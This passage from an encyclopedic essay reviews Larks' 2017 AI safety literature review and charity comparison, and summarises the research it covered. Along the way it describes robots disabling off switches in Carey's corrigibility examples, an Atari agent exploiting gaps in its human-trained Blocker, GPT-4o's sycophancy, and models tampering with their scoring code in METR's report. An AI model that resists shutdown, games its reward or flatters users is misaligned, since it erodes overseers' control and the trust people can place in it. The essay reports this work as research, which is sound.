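# Larks' 2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison

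## What the review set out to do and how it judged charities

The *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* surveys a year of research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Larks, a pseudonymous donor, published it on 20 December 2017 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give their money and time where they do the most good. A copy went up on LessWrong, an older site with many of the same readers. The review is the second of six that Larks wrote, one for each year from 2016 to 2021.

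Larks wrote the review because several research groups wanted donations and, as far as Larks knew, nobody else was comparing them. Larks modelled it on GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and on securities analysts, who study companies for investors. The charity comparison did not catch on. A later survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, mentions "the late Larks reviews" only to explain that directing donations is not its main aim. One plausible reason, given in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, is that drawing conclusions for donors from a year's research is much harder than summarising it.

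The review deals with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Six organisations have a section of their own:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was then a centre for mathematical research on AI safety. Its main programme, agent foundations, asks how an ideal agent should reason, decide and model itself.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, studies how machines could learn what people value. Some of its papers concern corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by people.
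- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in Oxford, worked under Nick Bostrom on many existential risks, AI among them.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is its rough counterpart in Cambridge.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) was a small group under Seth Baum and Tony Barrett.
- AI Impacts, smaller still and loosely tied to MIRI, studied AI strategy and when human-level AI might arrive.

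The field's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Larks also mentions papers from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, but does not present the laboratories as places to donate.

### From papers to dollars

Larks first read the year's papers on existential risk, starting from December 2016 because a review published in December misses that month's work. Larks then judged each organisation's output and compared it with its budget to get average cost-effectiveness, the output per dollar already spent. Donors need to know marginal cost-effectiveness, the extra output the next dollar would buy, so Larks also asked what might make it higher or lower than the average.

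One such factor is the funding gap, which is the money an organisation could use well minus the money it has or expects. If the gap is zero, another donation does little, however good the organisation's papers are. Another factor is size. In the 2016 edition, Larks argued that very small groups scale badly because they rely on founders who will work for almost nothing and have hardly anyone to coordinate with, and they lose both advantages as they hire. A very small group's average output per dollar therefore probably overstates what it would achieve with more money.

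None of this produces a score. GiveWell can count years of life and an analyst can count profits, but nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the chance of catastrophe. Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and the result is one well-read person's weighing of papers against budgets. Some of the budget figures are uncertain too. CSER works on other risks as well, so Larks had to estimate the share that went to AI (a bit less than half). The two copies of the review also give different figures for CSER's total budget. It is $750,000 on LessWrong and £750,000, about a third more at the exchange rate of the time, on the Forum, where Larks corrected the CSER numbers four days after publication.

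Larks also judged papers by replaceability, which the 2016 edition explains as whether AI researchers with no concern for safety would have written the paper anyway. If they would have, a donor who pays for it has bought very little. This could be expressed as the paper's value times the probability that nobody else would have produced it, though Larks never put in numbers. MIRI benefited most from this criterion, since hardly anyone else would do agent foundations work.

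Asking whether someone else would have written a paper is useful, but low replaceability doesn't by itself show that the paper is valuable. Others may have lacked the insight, or they may not have thought the paper worth writing. Only the first factor in the product can distinguish these cases, and Larks found it hard to judge for abstract mathematics. Conversely, a result that others would reach five years later still has value if having it sooner matters.

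Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, mainly to keep the organisations accountable. In the 2016 edition, Larks pointed out that if only researchers' talent mattered, it would hardly matter which institute employed them.

### What counted as output

Larks judged charities almost entirely on their papers, for two reasons. Papers are much easier to measure than outreach. Interest in AI safety had grown a great deal during 2017, but it was hard to say who deserved the credit. Larks also believed that progress has to come from persuading AI researchers, and that good published work is what persuades them.

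These reasons conflict. If the goal is to persuade researchers, then conferences, workshops and open letters may be the most valuable work in the field, yet the rule excludes them. Larks had already faced this problem in the 2016 edition with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that got many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on AI safety, which a White House report then cited. Larks thought consensus-building was the group's main work but could not tell how much of the change in opinion it had caused. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to score the work, but it isn't evidence that the work is worth less than a paper.

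The rule also affects research in other formats. MIRI pointed Larks to posts on its own research forum as some of its best work of the year. Larks held off on crediting them until someone wrote them up as papers, but conceded that 2017 looked like a down year for MIRI without the posts, and that its research might have been speeding up if they were counted. There is a decent case for the strict rule, since outsiders and newcomers who want to join the field can't easily evaluate scattered posts. But some researchers have good reason to publish nothing, for instance when a result would also help people build dangerous systems. Larks discusses this problem in the 2021 edition and finds no solution. A donor who funds secret work may be paying charlatans, while one who refuses gives researchers a reason to reveal what they should keep secret.

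Larks gave no credit for papers from the previous year. MIRI's *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, was a large part of why Larks had endorsed MIRI the year before. Larks excluded it in 2017 because nobody should get credit for the same work two years running. That rule suits a prize better than a donation, which pays for future work. A strong paper from fifteen months ago is still evidence of what a group can do, and Open Philanthropy used *Logical Induction* as such evidence when it made a large grant to MIRI in 2017.

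Judging charities on a single year is reliable only if their output is steady. Larks hoped it was, but it probably wasn't. Larks found no MIRI paper from 2017 to match its big one of 2016, and a single paper can decide how good a year looks for an institute of that size. Slow publication distorts the comparison further, because research on a new subject is hard to get through peer review within a year. In the 2016 edition, Larks had criticised CSER for going several years without public research. A commenter who had been CSER's only employee in its early days replied that its first researcher arrived in autumn 2015.

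Larks accepted that judging by track record puts young organisations at a disadvantage. The newer a group is, the more of its money should come from people who know it well. Once it has results that strangers can check, it can turn to larger pools of less expert money, as start-ups do on their way to becoming public companies. This division of labour makes sense for a donor without inside knowledge, but it leaves the riskiest decisions to the people most prone to back founders who talk well or move in their own social circle, so a founder with a good idea but no such connections gets nothing from either pool. Larks describes this bias in the 2021 edition.

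### The argument against public outreach

Larks did more than leave outreach out of the count. The review argues that policy outreach to the general public is "probably negative in expectation", which is to say that on average it does more harm than good. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. On technical subjects, governments make policy in consultation with outside experts and interest groups. Subjects on which the general population has strong views are an exception.
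2. Useful AI policy therefore has to wait for agreement among the experts, in this case the top machine learning researchers at places like Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu.
3. Pushing for regulation directly makes that agreement less likely. Researchers will take it as hostile and file it with ignorant opposition to genetically modified food or nuclear power, and the field will split into camps as happened over climate change.
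4. People who see safety law as a burden to evade are harder to persuade to be careful voluntarily, and the law itself may achieve nothing.

Larks could think of one field, nuclear power, where scientists were fairly content with punitive safety rules, and many of the people who first raised the alarm there were scientists. The whole argument had appeared almost word for word in the 2016 edition, and it remained, lightly revised, in the 2021 edition.

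The first premise makes an exception for when the public holds strong views on AI, since policy is then no longer a quiet matter between officials and experts. The second premise is hard to refute because it includes the word "useful". An apparent counterexample is the large AI regulation that the European Union had proposed by 2021, before senior researchers had signed a common warning about extinction. Larks could fairly answer that this regulation, which became the AI Act, was not useful. In the 2021 edition, Larks complains that the proposal regulates uses such as biometrics, takes no account of how powerful a system is, and would exempt general systems outside the high-risk uses.

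MIRI published theorems in 2017, and technical research remained its main focus until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). It now campaigns to raise the alarm about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In January 2024, its chief executive gave two reasons for the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024): safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and events such as the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers much readier to discuss extinction. MIRI's goal is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024).

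As a result, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's governance team, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. MIRI projected spending about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. That research is now largely about governance, and only a small amount of technical safety work continues.

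MIRI's change of mind about its own best use of money doesn't show that outreach would have been wise in 2017, because Bourgon's case rests on a political opening and despair about the research, neither of which existed then. The evidence that outreach has had an effect is also thin, and comes from the campaigners. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. Donors are convinced, though. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, on top of the $3.4 million raised in a fundraiser.

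Some readers have doubted the new course on grounds close to Larks's. One commenter on Bourgon's post expected MIRI to fail at politics but succeed in putting people off technical research. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, with a video meant for cinemas, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence would kill anyone. Viewers might confuse the word with the Trump administration's "Super Intelligence", a new label for AI in general.

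Experts still matter a great deal to these campaigns, which supports Larks's view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) relies on a statement about extinction risk widely endorsed by senior researchers, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of a campaign to prohibit the technology, opens with the warnings of "top experts". AI now resembles the nuclear exception, with scientists among those raising the alarm. But the opening that Bourgon describes came from a consumer product, whereas the review's proposed way to influence policy was through good papers.

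Legislators have meanwhile gone further than the first two premises suggest. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in the United States and Britain now seek to ban superintelligent AI, amid growing fear of systems that escape human control. The bills may not become law, but the premise that AI policy belongs to officials and experts still looks like the weakest part of the argument in hindsight. The claim that campaigning antagonises researchers may be right, but these events provide no evidence either way.

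Larks also moved some way towards regulation. After the series ended, Larks proposed a plan, *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, in which a regulator raises the permitted size of training runs each January, evaluates together all the models submitted by the end of June, and approves the safe ones in December. Replying to comments, Larks agreed that political will was a big issue and described the plan as less destructive to anyone's interests than a total pause. Larks was clearly still worried about making enemies.

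### Disclosures

Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name, had volunteered very briefly at the charity Giving What We Can, and had once applied for a job at FHI. Larks had friends at MIRI, FHI, CSER, CHAI and AI Impacts, but none at GCRI, and suggested that readers who worried about bias should give GCRI extra weight. Having no friends there also meant that Larks had less first-hand knowledge of GCRI. Larks had no financial ties to the organisations beyond donations, and no romantic ties to anyone who had ever worked at them.

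MIRI, CSER, GCRI and AI Impacts each saw a draft of the relevant sections before publication, and two other people helped review a draft. Showing a charity its own assessment catches factual errors but may also soften the verdict, and readers can't check which happened.

This was a full account by the standards of the field. In the 2016 edition, Larks had called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI painful to read, because Larks hoped that analysts and their subjects would not share a house or date each other's colleagues. Larks could not keep to that standard for the whole series. In the 2021 edition, Larks warned of many new conflicts, some kept secret because of another ethical constraint, and told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation in the review.

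## Technical research: MIRI, CHAI, FHI and OpenAI

### MIRI: one AI for two parties

Two countries might build one powerful AI together instead of racing to build their own. They would then have to agree on how much it should serve each of them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what they should agree to if they also disagree about the facts.

If the parties share the same beliefs, their deal can give each party's interests a fixed weight and have the AI maximise the weighted sum, as the economist John Harsanyi recommended. Critch proved that if their beliefs differ, both can expect to do better under a different deal. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal improves one party's prospects without worsening the other's, where each party judges its prospects by its own beliefs. Under any such deal, the AI uses each party's beliefs to estimate what is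 good for that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the AI then observes.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives a claim a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.2. If the claim proves true, the weights become 4 to 1 in Alice's favour. After three independent claims of this kind, all true, they are 64 to 1. The AI will then side with Bob only if he would gain more than 64 times what Alice would lose.

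Critch's proof uses a hidden coin. On heads, the world works as Alice thinks and only her wishes count. On tails, the same is true for Bob. The AI never sees the coin, but it can update its probability of heads as it observes the world, and this probability behaves exactly like Alice's weight.

In the paper's cake example, half the cake is worth 20 to either Alice or Bob, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure the tint will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing. No fixed pair of weights leads to that policy.

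Larks liked the paper but was surprised by the result, and took it as a reason to doubt the assumption that each party would judge the deal by its current beliefs. Larks thought someone who expects the AI to be smarter than they are should want it to learn about the world and use what it learns on their behalf, rather than "decide I was a moron" and ignore them from then on. Larks did see a possible use between well-informed states, where the hope of getting the better of the other side might make a deal more attractive than an arms race.

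Kosoy, whose work the review also covers, replied in the comments that the result is intuitive once you see the AI as a bet. Say Alice believes that Alpha Centauri has more than ten planets, Bob believes that it has fewer, and each knows the other's view and thinks it foolish. An AI that favours whichever of them is right looks like an excellent deal to both. Critch's paper already gives this interpretation, using an example in which Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't.

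This explains why both would sign, but doesn't show that signing is wise. In the cake example, the two people's benefits add up to 40 if they share and 30 if they bet, whatever colour the robot sees. The bet adds value only according to their forecasts, at least one of which is badly wrong.

Larks's complaint is easier to answer. The AI does learn on Bob's behalf, starting from his beliefs, and he can protect himself by being less sure of them. If he had given each claim a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, he would be behind by 8 to 1 after three claims. So the rule mostly penalizes overconfidence, and it applies only to people who know each other's views and still won't change their own. Critch also acknowledged that ignoring one party completely is Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine which deal is fair, and that the parties may gain by lying about what they believe.

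### The rest of MIRI's year

Much of MIRI's other published work in 2017 gave better explanations of old ideas. Larks described *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* as basically an easier version of *Logical Induction*, and *Functional Decision Theory* as a new exposition of decision theory that MIRI had been developing for years. *Cheating Death in Damascus* didn't seem to contain much new either. Kosoy's paper on estimating the probability of mathematical statements with limited computing power looked new and impressive, though Larks admitted to not really understanding it.

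Much of MIRI's new work in 2017 was in forum posts, which Larks declined to credit, so the year looked weaker than 2016. One group of posts considered agents in a game that have to model each other. It posed and then solved the problem of how to find agents whose models of one another are stable. Larks did take the forum posts as evidence that MIRI was still doing research.

Larks also enjoyed some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing for a general audience. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* convinced Larks that there might be no clear signal even when human-level AI is imminent. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* seemed good to Larks too, but only loosely related to AI.

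Larks complained that outsiders could hardly judge MIRI's work, yet gave little credit to the papers that made it easier to judge. It is fair, though, to treat explaining a result as less of an achievement than finding one. Larks concluded that MIRI was a long-shot bet on its own view of the problem, and basically irreplaceable if that view is right. The bet became even harder to assess after 2018, when MIRI stopped publishing most of its new research.

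### CHAI and the off switch

One of MIRI's 2017 papers replied to work by CHAI. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the AI is unsure what people want.

In their game, a robot tries to do what a human wants but doesn't know how much the human would value an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6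 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If a lightning strike were equally likely to trip the switch whether the action was good or bad, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

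If the human in the example chooses wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, so the robot should still wait unless the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer errors. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it should stop waiting when the error rate passes 18%. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't show an off switch to a toddler on the way to preschool. Their analysis used simple assumptions about beliefs and mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary ones and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

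In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a person wants from the person's orders. If people sometimes give bad orders, an ideal robot of this kind does better on average than one that always obeys, but only because it sometimes disobeys. In simulations, a robot whose model omitted some of the things people care about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, which is the safer mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended erring on the side of obedience for now. They also proposed that the robot obey its first ten or so orders, check whether its model can account for them, and keep obeying if it can't.

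Carey replied for MIRI in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is CHAI's framework in which a machine learns its goal from a human. Carey objects that the machine's incentive to accept shutdown depends on its model including the right possibilities.

If the robot in the first example gives the bad case a probability of zero, acting and waiting are now both worth 10, because the robot expects the human to agree. But if there is even a 1% chance that the human presses the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.9, and the robot does better to disable the switch. If the human does press it, the robot can only treat this as a mistake, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

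In Carey's examples, the fault is a sign error. The true value of an action is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One time in ten, the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. If θ is 1, the action is worth −50 but the faulty robot computes +54, so it goes ahead whatever the human orders. This happens in 5% of cases and produces an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in the other 95%.

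Carey then tried some repairs:

- If the designers hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the human can get an average of 0.9. However, a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations in which anyone can press it.
- If they give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when nothing is wrong.
- If they set the reward so that the robot is indifferent to shutdown, it will still remove the switch if it can put the parts to some slightly profitable use.

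Carey wanted an AI system to have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides everything else, and to have no incentive to remove that module.

Larks agreed that people would very likely get some part of an advanced AI's values wrong, but wasn't sure that Carey's examples added much. The examples assume that the human gives a wrong order less than 1% of the time, so Larks thought the robot should treat a shutdown command as very strong evidence, yet it ignores the command. Carey replied in the comments that this was more or less the point, because a value learner only learns about the variables in its model, but conceded that the presentation could have been better.

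Larks is right about a robot that gives the bad case a small probability instead of zero. If that probability is 1% and the human errs 1% of the time, the human pressing the switch raises it to 50%. The action's expected value then falls to −5, and the robot accepts shutdown. Carey is right about the robot with the sign error, which can learn only θ. The action looks good to that robot whether θ is 0 or 1, so extra evidence can't help.

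Overall, Larks thought CHAI's papers were thoughtful but did not show that corrigibility, at least in the strength needed, comes naturally. Milli and colleagues might have agreed, since they wrote that a robot's model of human preferences would almost certainly be wrong. Their test for a wrong model can also fail. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the test and then picks the bad action forever. Larks found this one of the more interesting arguments in Carey's paper.

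Critch and a co-author restated Carey's point as an established result in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds a difficulty that arises even if the model includes the true goal. Suppose the true goal has one best action, and a rival goal has two best actions, one of which is the same. A robot that starts out undecided between the goals and watches a near-perfect human take the shared action ends up only two-thirds sure of the true goal. Watching the human do it again in the same situation could raise that figure, but if both goals have the same best actions, the robot learns nothing about which goal is true.

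### FHI's experiment with human overseers

FHI asked to be left out of the comparison, so Larks gives no opinion on whether to fund it. Larks was disappointed because FHI had published an impressive list of papers and would have been a strong candidate.

The review briefly describes one FHI experiment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. This is a problem if some of the errors are catastrophic. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn to play Atari video games and blocked any catastrophic action before it happened. After about four and a half hours, the researchers replaced the person with the Blocker, a second program they had trained to imitate the person's decisions.

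Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as one. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner dying on the first level. Without oversight, the programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

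An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed to stop the program from gaining points by dying. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points there. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, which was to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training data, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. The program had found the gap in its supervision by trying many actions, without any intent to deceive.

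Large penalties alone didn't prevent catastrophes either. A program that was penalized but never blocked continued to cause them at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because it kept forgetting how bad they were.

The negative result is the amount of human labour required. The human time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But catastrophes become much rarer once a program has learned to avoid most of them. If there were only one in every 100,000 observations, the same calculation would give 110 days, even though the rule and the game are both very simple. For the harder game Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

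Larks was most impressed that the team published this at all, since researchers rarely report that their approach won't work. But the team concluded only that its implementation would not scale, and it suggested several ways to reduce the labour, such as calling the human only when the program encounters unfamiliar situations.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in robot training with human intervention, an operator generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. It proposes giving these jobs to a second learning program and keeping the human as a backup. This is close to what Saunders and colleagues were attempting.

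FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

### Learning from human preferences

Larks's favourite paper of the year was possibly one by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks for which nobody can write down a reward, but where people know good behaviour when they see it. Their method runs three processes at once:

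1. The program acts, and learns to get as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict reward from these choices.

The reward model assumes that people choose clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. A lead of 1 means that people should prefer the clip about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Chess ratings turn differences in strength into chances of winning in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

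The method used little human feedback. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The program learned a lot in most of them and beat the standard method at the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Qbert. In one of the most striking results, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Labour for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

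Larks hadn't expected the experiment to work so well, and saw it as an application of Christiano's idea of bootstrapping, in which people train an AI that then trains another AI, and so on. The experiment includes only the first step of this process, in which people train a reward model that then trains the program. Christiano and colleagues note that the experiment could also count as a case of CHAI's framework in which the human can only state preferences.

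In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations to the method to give the program a head start, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recounts. OpenAI then took the method from games to language by having people compare pieces of text instead of video clips, first for simple writing tasks in 2019 and then for summaries in 2020. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used comparisons to train a general language model to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of their model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, came out later that year, and other companies' chatbots followed. Developers now combine human comparisons with judgements by other AI models and with automatic checks, such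 as whether a program passes its tests.

Larks was right to see the paper as important, but later events make it hard to apply the review's standard for giving credit. Larks didn't want to give much credit to work that makes AI safer in small ways without addressing the big problems, because it probably speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. Learning from preferences made language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, and investment followed. It is still hard to say whether it did more to make AI safer or to speed up its development, and nobody could have known in 2017.

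Some of the method's weaknesses were already visible in the original experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points but also without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program maximised that part. Collecting feedback throughout training helped. Another weakness is the method's assumption about how people choose. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, warns that the usual formula ignores systematic human biases and so may infer preferences badly.

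Such a bias showed up in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People like agreeable answers, so training a model on their ratings makes it more agreeable.

Automatic grading has a similar problem. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tampering with the code that scored them. In Pong, anyone watching could see that something had gone wrong, but as models take on work that people can't easily check, more feedback may only teach them to produce work that looks good.

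In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals that they can't. For example, an AI could learn to reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. If such systems come to do most of the important work, he wrote, people could gradually lose their ability to steer society.

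## Strategy research on small budgets: GCRI, CSER and AI Impacts

A program that learns from people's comparisons takes on their preferences, and Seth Baum of GCRI asked who those people should be. This is a question for strategy research, which covers who is building advanced AI, when it might arrive and what society should do about it. GCRI and AI Impacts worked mainly on strategy, CSER worked on it in part, and all three had less money than MIRI.

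### Whose values an AI should learn

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing an AI's ethics by having it learn them from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would have a superintelligent AI work out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argued that designers must still choose, because society has no single set of ethical views for a machine to find. Baum thought they must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The review covers the paper because the journal accepted it in September 2017.

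Deciding whose views count is difficult. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and nobody can ask future generations or livestock for their views. A farm robot that learns only from people may go on treating animals as people do now, while one that also learns from the animals might conclude that it should set them free. If AI systems counted too, they could soon outnumber everyone else because they are easy to copy.

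On measurement, Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Either method could be said to find her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people care about the future. Their discount rates range from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing.

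Combining the views can fail even when everyone's ranking is clear. Suppose X ranks three options A, B, C, while Y ranks them B, C, A and Z ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. Asking how strongly people feel can break the cycle, but then somebody has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and some people refuse to trade off some of their values at all.

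The designers also cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because any procedure for asking people who should count depends on a prior choice of whom to ask. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which began with men voting for it.

Larks liked the paper, especially its discussion of who should count, a question that seemed to need a philosophical answer rather than a machine learning one. Baum argued that, without an independent standard of "better", nobody can defend polling a crowd on the grounds that crowds get better answers. Larks was not fully convinced, because by the law of large numbers the average of many views might come close to the true ethics even if nobody could check it.

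Averaging works if people's errors are independent and cancel out. If each person's answer is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, the average of 10,000 answers is typically off by only 0.1. But if everyone also shares a bias of 3 points in favour of people alive today, the average stays about 3 points off however many people you ask. Larks has a decent reply about averaging, but it doesn't address Baum's worry about whether future generations and animals are included, which is about shared bias. Larks also found it ironic that a paper so concerned with bias showed its author's left-wing views so clearly.

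The problem has since become practical, because companies train chatbots on feedback from many people who disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues that developers should use social choice, the study of how groups reach decisions, to combine this feedback. Seth Baum had wanted attention to shift from social choice to the decisions that come before it, but both positions require designers to make those decisions knowingly. At present they often don't. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values only implicitly. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum later added that people could rig the result by changing the society an AI learns from, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide.

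### Counting the projects

Baum's largest work of 2017 was *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). He tried to find every active project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can handle many kinds of problem instead of just one. He searched the AGI field's own journal and conference proceedings, the web and Google Scholar, and added projects he already knew of. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. For each one, he recorded its size, country, type of institution, stated goals, attention to safety and any military connections, and whether it published its code.

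Academic projects tended to say that they wanted to advance knowledge, and they did less about safety than corporate projects, which tended to say that they wanted to benefit humanity. Nearly all the projects were in the United States or allied countries, which Baum thought could simplify policymaking, although most published their code for anyone to use. Since then, Chinese laboratories have begun releasing many of the leading models that anyone can download.

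Larks called the survey a huge project, learned a lot from it and noticed no mistakes. Larks was surprised that Baum listed the safety engagement of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal general agent, as unspecified, since researchers at the Australian National University who worked on such models had written many safety papers. Larks's one criticism was that the survey did too little to separate serious contenders from the rest, as DeepMind seemed far more capable than many of the small groups it listed.

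Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, adding readers' suggestions and searches of GitHub and the company database Crunchbase. They counted 72 active projects and concluded that there had been 70 in 2017, so the first survey had missed at least 25. Many of the newly found projects were small companies, so missing them matters little to a donor worried about catastrophe.

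The update also supports Larks's criticism. The four largest projects by number of staff were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, neither of which produced anything like today's AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found little change in the field between 2017 and 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends. Counting projects and staff could not show that OpenAI was pulling ahead.

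Larks was less convinced by another of Baum's 2017 papers, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. People worried about present harms such as discrimination often argue with people worried about future catastrophe, and Baum proposed that both unite against those who aren't worried at all. Larks couldn't see why anyone would agree. The long-term side had little to offer because it spent little time attacking near-term worries, and getting the near-term side to stop its criticism seemed about as hard as converting it. The first point is good, but the second seems too pessimistic, because political allies often stop attacking each other's causes without adopting them.

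### AI Impacts asks the researchers

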